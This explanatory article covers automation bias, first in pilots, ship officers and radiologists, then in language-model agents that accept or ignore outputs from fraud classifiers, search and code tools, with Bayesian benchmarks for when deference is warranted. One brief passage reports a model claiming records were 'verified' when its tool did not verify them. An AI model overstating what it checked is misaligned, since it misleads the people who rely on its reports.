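# Automation bias in language models that use the outputs of other automated systems

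## What is automation bias, and how could a language model have it?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself, and so to repeat the system's errors. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, and researchers later looked for it in clinics and offices. More recently, several groups have asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do the same when they read the output of search engines, classifiers and other software.

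A shipping accident shows automation bias in people. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed the ship was some 17 miles from there. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a cable that separated from the satellite antenna about 52 minutes after the ship left port. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and, on this ship, made no correction for wind or current. The receiver, in a room behind the main console, chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on its screen. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it steered by the estimated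 position for the remaining thirty-odd hours of the voyage.

The officers had better evidence available. A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the ship's true position where it grounded. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the proper lane would not normally see, and then blue and white water dead ahead. When an expected buoy failed to appear, the officer on watch told the captain that he had seen it. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The crew plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plot was bound to agree with it. The investigators listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge among the probable causes, along with poor training and deficient equipment design.

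### Commission, omission and complacency

The term "automation bias" comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in simulated flights, they and their colleagues apply it to errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This heuristic, or rule of thumb, works well most of the time. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka acknowledges that automated aids are generally accurate and says the problem is relying on them indiscriminately.

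A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output despite available evidence that contradicts it. Skitka gave students a simplified cockpit on a computer screen, with gauges, a map and an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Six times in a session, the aid recommended an action that those instruments contradicted, and the students complied about four of those times.

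An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed at Romulus, Michigan, while its crew tried to take off with the wings in the wrong configuration. The onboard warning system did not alert the crew, who, according to the NTSB, had apparently relied on it instead of checking the flaps and slats themselves.

*Complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little because it has usually been right. The habit presumably lasts because it usually does no harm. The NTSB cites three airliner accidents between 1972 and 1985 in which pilots failed to monitor their instruments during automated flight, including one involving a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The GPS on the Royal Majesty had performed well for three and a half years, and the investigators thought this might explain why the officers had stopped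 following the traditional practice of using two independent sources of position.

People also rely on automation too little. In a 1997 paper on how operators treat automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance *misuse* and the neglect or underuse of automation *disuse*. They blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of frauds but wrongly flags 1% of honest transactions. In a million transactions, it raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. A clerk who sees eleven false alarms for every real one will start dismissing alarms, including the real ones. Both terms assume there is a right amount of reliance, which depends on how often the system is right and what else its user knows.

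### How a tool output reaches a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well. They then train it further to answer questions usefully. When it answers, the model can draw on information stored in those numbers during training and on the text it is continuing, which researchers call the *context*.

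A tool call is also text. The developer describes the available tools in the context, and the model calls one by writing a request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and any inputs, such as a transaction number. An ordinary program detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model then continues writing. A fraud score therefore arrives as a few characters in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions, the user's question and the model's own earlier words. The format usually labels the score as tool output, which shows where it came from but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

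An *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop of tool calls until a task is finished. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, used a very simple loop. When the model writes a line marked ACTION, the program calls a tool and feeds the output back, and the model writes again. A line marked ANSWER ends the episode, and the model can make at most six tool calls. Because each step starts from the text that earlier steps produced, a wrong number that the model accepts early on can affect every later step.

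The tool can be almost any software. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a web search, a code executor and a second language model that summarized documents. Agents need these tools for facts they did not learn in training and for calculations they cannot do reliably. But all of them can return something plausible and false. A search can pick up a bad source, a summary can misstate a paper, and a program can contain a mistake made by the model that wrote it.

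### A model that reviews fraud scores

A payment company might use a *fraud classifier*, a program that has learned from past cases to give each transaction a score between 0 and 1. The company sends doubtful transactions to a language model, which can look up more evidence and must return a verdict. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, built a system of this kind on simulated mobile-money data. The reviewing agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, and saw only transactions that scored between 0.2 and 0.8. It could request the transaction's details, the score and the five features that affected it most, the accounts' links to other accounts, and the distance to known fraudulent and honest transactions. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a literature review, found that most of the fraud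 papers it covered also place language models in selective or supporting roles around an existing workflow.

Like the officer, the reviewing model has to make a decision with an instrument's reading and other evidence available. Definitions of automation bias usually assume that a person is deciding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, describes it as a tendency of technology users. Liu and Gao (2026) apply the idea directly to language models in *Trusting the Tool*, a study of models that audit computer code with the help of an analysis program. They write that language models that consume tool output "are in the position of the human user".

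The concept of a commission error applies directly to language models. For example, a model might see a fraud score of 0.75 and call a payment fraudulent, even though the details show the usual amount of rent going to the usual landlord.

An omission error requires a problem that the classifier fails to detect. Sharma planted forty artificial fraud rings in the data, each moving money among five accounts, and a classifier that lacked information about links between accounts missed 9 of the 39 ring transactions in the test set. A reviewing model that treated a low score as clearance and did not request the account links would miss the same transactions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, records a similar error by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model called a tool named verify_wellness_evidence, which does not assess whether the locations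 in a set of records are plausible. The correct response was to decline to report the findings as verified, but the model concluded that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment".

Complacency is harder to attribute to a language model. The ship's officers had years of experience with their GPS, whereas Sharma's agent began each case with only a case number and no record of the classifier's earlier performance. If a model in that position checks too little because tools are usually right, it must have learned this in training or been given the tool's record in its context. Researchers can count how often a model checks, but it is much harder to show why it doesn't.

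Sharma's own results include disuse. The agent departed from the classifier in eight of sixty cases, each time clearing a transaction that the classifier had scored above 0.5, and it was wrong in six of them. One of the six was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 with a score of 0.677, paid to an account that had received money from nine different senders. In its written rationale the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence", but it cleared the transaction because the nearest honest reference case (at a distance of 0.014) was closer than the nearest fraudulent one (0.072). The agent relied too little on the classifier while relying on another tool, the one that computed distances, so a description of a model as over-reliant or under-reliant should specify which tool it concerns. Eight disagreements by one older model are also not enough to establish whether such reviewers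 generally rely too much or too little on a classifier.

"Bias" here means a pattern of behaviour in which a model's answers, across many cases, move further towards tool outputs than the evidence warrants. When Liu and Gao write that models "trust" an analyser's assurances, they are summarising counts of verdicts, without implying anything about whether a model feels confidence or anything else.

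### Asking the model without the tool

The comparison with people assumes that the model has a judgment of its own that the tool output could displace. A passenger who knows nothing about navigation is hardly showing automation bias when he believes the GPS, because he has no judgment of his own to set against it. Researchers can test this assumption by asking the model the same question without the tool.

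Yang and colleagues asked each question three times without a tool and counted the model as able to answer it if at least two of the three answers were correct. They then supplied a wrong tool output and measured how often it appeared in the final answer to questions the model could answer without the tool. They call this share the *override rate*. Their fourteen models averaged 85.3% on arithmetic problems without a code executor and 54.7% on factual questions without a search engine, so there were many correct answers that a wrong output could replace.

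Wang and Vemuri compared an agent's answers with the raw output of its tool, a classifier that sorts scientific papers into forty subject classes, and with the answers the same agent gave without the classifier. Both comparisons are needed because high agreement with a tool is weak evidence of automation bias by itself, since two accurate systems will agree most of the time anyway. Without the classifier, the largest model was right on only 16% to 42% of the papers, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of its neighbours in the citation network. It therefore had less accuracy to lose by deferring to its tool than the models doing arithmetic did.

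In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) had an agent answer a yes-or-no question about a radiology image, then gave it a false finding and had it answer again. They counted commission errors only in cases where the agent's first answer was correct, so those errors can't be explained by the agent having been wrong from the start. However, making people decide before they see a computer's advice is known to reduce their over-reliance, so an agent that answers first may defer less than one that sees the tool output first.

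Automation bias is also harder to detect in fraud review because a verdict has only two values. If a code executor returns 41.7 instead of 38.2 and the model reports 41.7, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a model that wavers between "fraud" and "not fraud" will sometimes reach the classifier's wrong answer on its own, and only repeated runs without the score can show how often. Sharma's figures include eight disagreements and fifteen other cases in which the agent and classifier were both wrong. The agent may have followed the score in those fifteen cases, or it may have made the errors independently. Sharma compared the agent with the classifier, but not with the same agent without the score, so the results can't show which happened.

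## What have experiments on people found?

Most early experiments took place in flight simulators. In the simplest design, some people get an imperfect aid, others get none, and researchers compare how the two groups handle the same events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used this design with 80 students and the simplified cockpit described earlier.

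Skitka's report to NASA describes the procedure. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which required the most constant attention. At the same time, they had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Each session had 100 such events, spread over eight flights of just over eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

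The students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while the students without it missed 3% of the same events. On average, the aided students followed about four of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. The figures for missed events are the stronger evidence, because both groups had the same gauges and map, so the extra misses must come from having the aid. There is no such comparison for the wrong instructions, because only the aided students received them.

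In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. On those events, the aided students averaged 5.6 correct responses and the unaided students 11.8. On the other 88, the averages were 83.0 and 71.9. At these rates, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance once it was wrong about roughly a fifth of events, assuming the students kept following it just as readily.

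The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still went along with most of its errors. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% in both cases.

Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots, rather than students, in simulated flights that contained similar traps. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" airliners, whose instruments appear on computer screens. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the simulated flight went from Los Angeles to San Francisco and used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded the pilots of five signs of an engine fire, besides the alert, that they could check. During the flight the alerting system gave a false fire warning, and virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards,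 the pilots answered that such a message was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some of this may be prudence. Ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft, while wrongly shutting down an engine loses some thrust, so a fire warning justifies action on weaker evidence than most messages do. But the evidence was too weak by the pilots' own standard. Equipment also seems to matter. In a separate study mentioned by Aviation Today, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

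When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to explain their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. So even a sincere account of checking the other instruments is poor evidence that the pilot checked them.

### Complacency over a longer session

Complacency ought to develop gradually as a system keeps working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested for it over four 30-minute sessions. The 40 participants flew a desktop simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its detection rate alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

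After about 20 minutes, participants using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than participants using one whose reliability changed. One of the constant routines was consistently poor, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. People may also watch a system less closely once its behaviour stops varying.

The effect also occurred only when participants had other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference. This is probably the paper's most useful result, because it rules out the idea that people stop watching any machine that usually works. Most equipment in use is like the constant routine but fails far less often, so half-hour sessions with frequent failures may understate how inattentive its users become.

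### Radiologists and physicians

Newer experiments mostly concern medicine, where software suggests readings of scans and chatbots suggest diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists at three levels of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, which did not exist. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to make the system seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

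| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so their difference in skill showed only when the suggestions were wrong. In those cases, even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time.

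These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones. The right suggestions presumably helped, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the figures don't predict errors in a clinic, because the radiologists were responding to a fictional product.

Software can lead people reading mammograms to accept a wrong category, an error of commission, or to miss a cancer it left unmarked, an error of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the software gave a false negative.

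Language models give advice in fluent prose with reasons attached, while some automated systems give only a category or a mark on an image. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, this difference could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested the idea directly. A 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did at least measure what happens when a language model's advice is wrong.

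Researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o along with conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know which version each participant had received, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

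Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the averages cover all six cases and the harm fell only on the three faulty ones, the drop in those three was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which would further reduce the measured effect. But the trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of good advice. The physicians' course did not fully protect them from faulty advice, and without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm.

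Advice that is sometimes wrong can still be useful on balance, as it was in Skitka's simulated cockpit. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank the possible diagnoses for a case, use a chatbot, and rank them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26, and the students who started out weakest gained the most. Students whose accuracy rose and students whose accuracy fell both rated the chatbot as more influential than the rest did. They evidently noticed that it had changed their minds, but did not appear able to tell whether the change was an improvement. No student ranked the diagnoses again without the chatbot, so some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts.

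### Why do people follow a wrong output?

Psychologists usually give three explanations: people move their attention elsewhere, they save effort, or they hand authority and responsibility to the machine.

According to the attention explanation, people can't watch everything, so when a machine is already monitoring the gauges, a busy operator looks at something else. This fits the 1993 experiment, in which complacency disappeared when participants had nothing else to do. It also fits eye-tracking data from the study of missed cancers. AuntMinnie reports that radiologists fixed their gaze less often and for less time in cases where the software had given a false negative. Skitka's results fit less well. If the aid had freed students from watching the gauges, one might expect them to steer better, but Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between students with and without it.

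People may also be able to check but not bother to. Skitka and colleagues wrote that most people will take "the road of least cognitive effort", and a machine that offers a ready answer makes that easier. But checking took little effort in their experiment, because the gauges and map were on the same screen as the aid's messages. Students with the aid also reported as much effort as students without it and found the task just as difficult. Those reports aren't conclusive, because people may not notice which checks they have dropped. But if people were only saving effort, they should also monitor less carefully when monitoring is their only task, and participants in the 1993 experiment did not become less careful in that condition.

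One explanation for automation bias involves authority and responsibility. People tend to comply with authorities, and may regard a computer as one because they think it knows more than they do. They also work less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. For example, people clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone. Sharing the monitoring with a computer might reduce a person's effort in the same way as sharing it with a human colleague.

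Skitka's questionnaire gives this some support. The more students agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks (a correlation of 0.66) or that it made their responses more accurate (0.59), the more commission errors they made. But they answered the questionnaire after the session, so those who had followed the aid may just have been describing what they had done. Skitka's table and her discussion of it contradict each other on whether greater confidence in the aid's reliability went with more errors or fewer.

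Experiments that tried to change people's sense of responsibility found smaller effects. Mosier and colleagues varied how much pilots had to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may also differ from other pilots in other ways, such as being more conscientious. In an experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Loafing may have cancelled out the benefit of having a second person watch the gauges.

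Some errors, though, are hard to attribute to inattention or laziness. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiologists in training graded breast images and decided how to manage the patient. Some of the AI risk estimates they saw were wrong. When the trainees graded an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. The reverse combination, a wrong grade with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. It looks as if the trainees gave up responsibility for the decision. A more charitable reading is that they took the estimate for additional information about the patient, which would be reasonable to use in choosing a treatment.

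People may therefore make commission errors because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they see it and give it too little weight. The pilots' false memories suggest that a warning may also change what people believe they saw. Commission errors may not all have the same cause, and the experiments rarely separate the possible causes.

### People who discount automated advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found the opposite of automation bias in *Algorithm Aversion*. Some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, and then all participants chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Participants were more willing to forgive errors by a person than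 errors by the model.

According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, roughly 75% of studies on the topic find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The magazine says this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's reliance on an AI tool changes with the number of errors they see. In their experiment, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

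A bidder who expected the same success rate to continue and cared only about average winnings would have offered up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. People bid less when the tool made more errors, but they didn't lower their bids enough, and they undervalued the tool most when it was most reliable. Aversion to algorithms may not explain the whole shortfall, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and could reasonably doubt that they would write them well. They may also have disliked gambling.

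In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease. The estimates did not improve diagnoses on average, although the system alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate less weight, relative to their own, than an ideal statistical reader would have. They also treated the two estimates as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

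This result conflicts less with the mammography results than it seems to. Dratsch and colleagues counted ratings on mammograms with wrong suggestions, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight that radiologists gave to advice across all cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. Radiologists can give advice too little weight on average and still be misled when it is badly wrong. The form of the advice also differed. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists probabilities, such as 60%, which leave much more of the decision to the radiologist than the suggested categories in the mammography study.

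In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. They found no such preference in samples of 605 and 904 people or among 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to this bias because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits cases.

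Their test uses a different standard from Skitka's. Someone who accepts too much advice from both algorithms and experts would pass it but still make commission errors. The test is good evidence against the idea that people are especially deferential to machines, but weaker evidence about whether they check a machine's advice.

The experiments on aversion also differ in design, because researchers typically show participants a tool's mistakes and then ask whether they want to use it. Skitka's students and Dratsch's radiologists already had the tool in front of them, and nobody pointed out its mistakes as they occurred. A person could decline a tool after watching it fail and still accept most of what it produces when required to work with it.

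### When is the effect large?

In their systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found 74 relevant studies, many of them on software that advises clinicians. They pooled the few that allowed it and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. The mammography experiment lacked this comparison, and the estimated effect is much smaller than the one in the table. The reviewers also identified heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and inexperience as conditions that can make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

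Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency appears mainly when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping, and considered attention central to both. They read the evidence as showing that novices and experts are both susceptible and that practice alone does not eliminate the problem.

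More recent evidence on experience is mixed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Nine readers are too few to establish that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study and the airline pilots clearly weren't.

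One plausible reason for the difference is that practice at the particular judgment matters more than general seniority. An expert who has seen many harmless vessels that resemble aneurysms can reject a false mark on sight. Airline pilots may have thousands of flying hours but have seen very few engine fires outside a simulator, so they have less experience to help them judge a fire warning.

No single rate of human automation bias therefore applies across settings. People are most likely to over-rely on an aid when they have other work to do and little practice at the judgment in question, and when the aid has behaved consistently and usually been right. An expert with time to check, or anyone who has just seen the aid fail, may well make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice.

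## When is following a tool a mistake?

A model that follows a wrong tool output gets that case wrong, but following the tool may still have been its best policy. If a tool is right more often than the model, and the model can't tell which cases are the exceptions, it does best by following the tool every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly notes that people whose AI adviser is more accurate than they are can improve by always taking its advice.

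High agreement with a tool is not evidence of bias. Wang and Vemuri call their paper-sorting agent a "parrot" because its answers matched the classifier's on 97.6% to 99.2% of papers. But the classifier was more accurate than the same model working without it. Across their three groups of papers, the classifier was right on 30%, 44% and 71%, and the model alone on 16%, 20% and 42%. A rational agent given only these averages would always have agreed with the classifier.

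### A benchmark for yes-or-no questions

Suppose a model has an answer to a yes-or-no question, and its tool returns the opposite one. Let *p* be the probability that the model's own answer is right, and *r* the tool's accuracy. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to fail on questions that the model gets wrong. They can disagree in only two ways. Either the model is right and the tool wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*), or the tool is right and the model wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)*r*. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the model's answer is right:

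odds for the model's answer = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a tool is 90% accurate on them, with errors independent of the model's. On average, the model is right on 80 questions, and the tool contradicts it on 8 of them. The model is wrong on the other 20, and the tool contradicts it on 18 of those. The model is right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, or 31%, so it should follow the tool when they disagree. If the tool is only 70% accurate, the model is right in 24 of 38 disagreements, or 63%, and should keep its answer. Under these assumptions, the model should follow the tool whenever the tool is more likely to be right than the model is.

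The *p* in the formula is how often the model is actually right in such cases, which may differ from how certain it sounds. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B and other models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rescaled to match its real accuracy. They then told the model another language model's answer and that adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and compared the new confidence with the Bayesian result. Under the formula, an adviser's agreement should multiply the odds by the same factor by which a contradiction divides them. The models gave contradictions much more weight than agreement.

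### Base rates

A single accuracy figure is often misleading, because a detector's flags and clearances are rarely equally reliable. Suppose 1% of transactions are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 90% of the fraudulent ones (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95% of the legitimate ones (its *specificity*). In 10,000 transactions, it flags 90 of the 100 frauds and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate transactions. Only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct, compared with 99.9% of its clearances. The classifier's overall accuracy is about 95%, but a model that applied that figure to each flag would call every flagged transaction a fraud and be wrong about five times in six.

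People, too, sometimes mistake a test's sensitivity for the chance that a positive result is correct. In an example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), only about 7% of women with one positive mammogram have breast cancer, but physicians sometimes put the figure at 80%, which is the test's sensitivity.

A flag that is right 15% of the time can still be useful. Suppose the reviewing model looks up the payment and finds something that is ten times as common in frauds as in honest payments, and that the classifier had not taken into account. The odds of fraud rise from 90:495 to 900:495, a probability of about 65%. Even without that evidence, if missing a fraud does ten times as much harm as holding up an honest payment, the model should hold any payment with more than a 9% chance of being fraudulent, so it should act on the flag even while believing the flag is probably false.

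The relevant base rate is the rate among the cases the model is given. Sharma's fraud reviewer received only transactions with middling scores, so the overall fraud rate would have been the wrong starting point. Some classifiers' scores already account for the base rate. If three quarters of the transactions that score 0.75 really are fraudulent, a model that lowers the score because fraud is rare counts that rarity twice.

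*Represented but misread* (2026) tested how language models use a base rate by giving them a sentence stating what share of a set of texts was AI-written. "Base" models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants, adjusted their judgments less than Bayes' rule implies. The assistant versions of two of them, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2, adjusted more than the rule implies, by an amount that depended on the wording. The paper treats the Bayesian figure as a reference point, not a standard that every sensible judge must meet, because a stated base rate may deserve less weight when conditions are changing.

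### When the model and the tool make the same errors

The benchmark's least realistic assumption is that the model's errors and the tool's errors are independent. If each is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 68 of 100 yes-or-no questions and are right on 64 of those, or 94%. If both are wrong on 12 questions instead of 4, with the same individual accuracy, they agree on 84 and are right on 72 of those, or 86%. If they share every error, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so agreement doesn't make the model's answer any more likely to be right.

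Shared errors also make a model less likely to be right when it disagrees with a more accurate tool. In the earlier example, with an 80% model and a 90% tool, the tool made two of its ten errors on questions that the model also got wrong. If that number rises to six, the model is right in 4 of 18 disagreements, or 22%, down from 31%. So a model whose errors overlap with those of a more accurate tool should treat agreement as weaker evidence that an answer is correct, and should defer to the tool more readily when they disagree.

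When the tool is another language model, its errors can overlap heavily with those of the model using it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Using more accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike.

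Tools that work differently from the model should be more informative. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2022) estimated that the correlation between judgments was about 0.4 for a person and an image classifier, and about 0.7 for two of the same kind. Combining a person with a classifier could therefore be more accurate than combining two people or two classifiers. By the same logic, a language model probably gains more from a code executor than from a second language model of equal accuracy.

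Models are also more likely to accept a tool's error when they tend to make the same error themselves. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gave models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer. Gemma 4 31B accepted the wrong answer 65% of the time when it was the model's own most common mistake on that problem, but 6% when it was a comparable number the model had not produced. Some of this is reasonable, since a tool output that matches the model's own guess should be more convincing if the tool reached it independently, but not otherwise.

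### What the measures can show

Researchers measure deference in several ways. The table shows how these measures differ for a model that would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly by itself, is equally unsure about all of them, and always follows its tool. It compares a 90% accurate tool with a 70% accurate one, assuming the tool's errors are independent of the model's.

| Measure | With the 90% tool | With the 70% tool |
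|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 100% | 100% |
| Adoption rate | 100% | 100% |
| Override rate | 100% | 100% |
| Gap to an oracle | 8 points | 24 points |
| Change from working without the tool | +10 points | −10 points |

Always following the tool is the best policy in one case and a mistake in the other, but the top three measures are identical.

*Agreement*, the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the tool output, includes many cases in which the model would have given that answer anyway. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this by measuring reliance only where the person and the AI disagree. They define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. The usual definition instead counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even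 when following it was reasonable given what the person knew. They also separate two ways of losing accuracy: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases. General advice to be more sceptical can fix only the overall rate.

The *adoption rate* is the share of wrong tool outputs that appear in the final answer. This may be all the user cares about, but as Yang and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish over-reliance, because models use tools for what they can't do alone. The *override rate* excludes cases the model couldn't have got right alone, so it shows that the tool output led the model to give up a right answer. Neither rate measures what happens when the tool is right. A model that ignored its tools would score zero on both, so Yang and colleagues also tested their agents with correct outputs.

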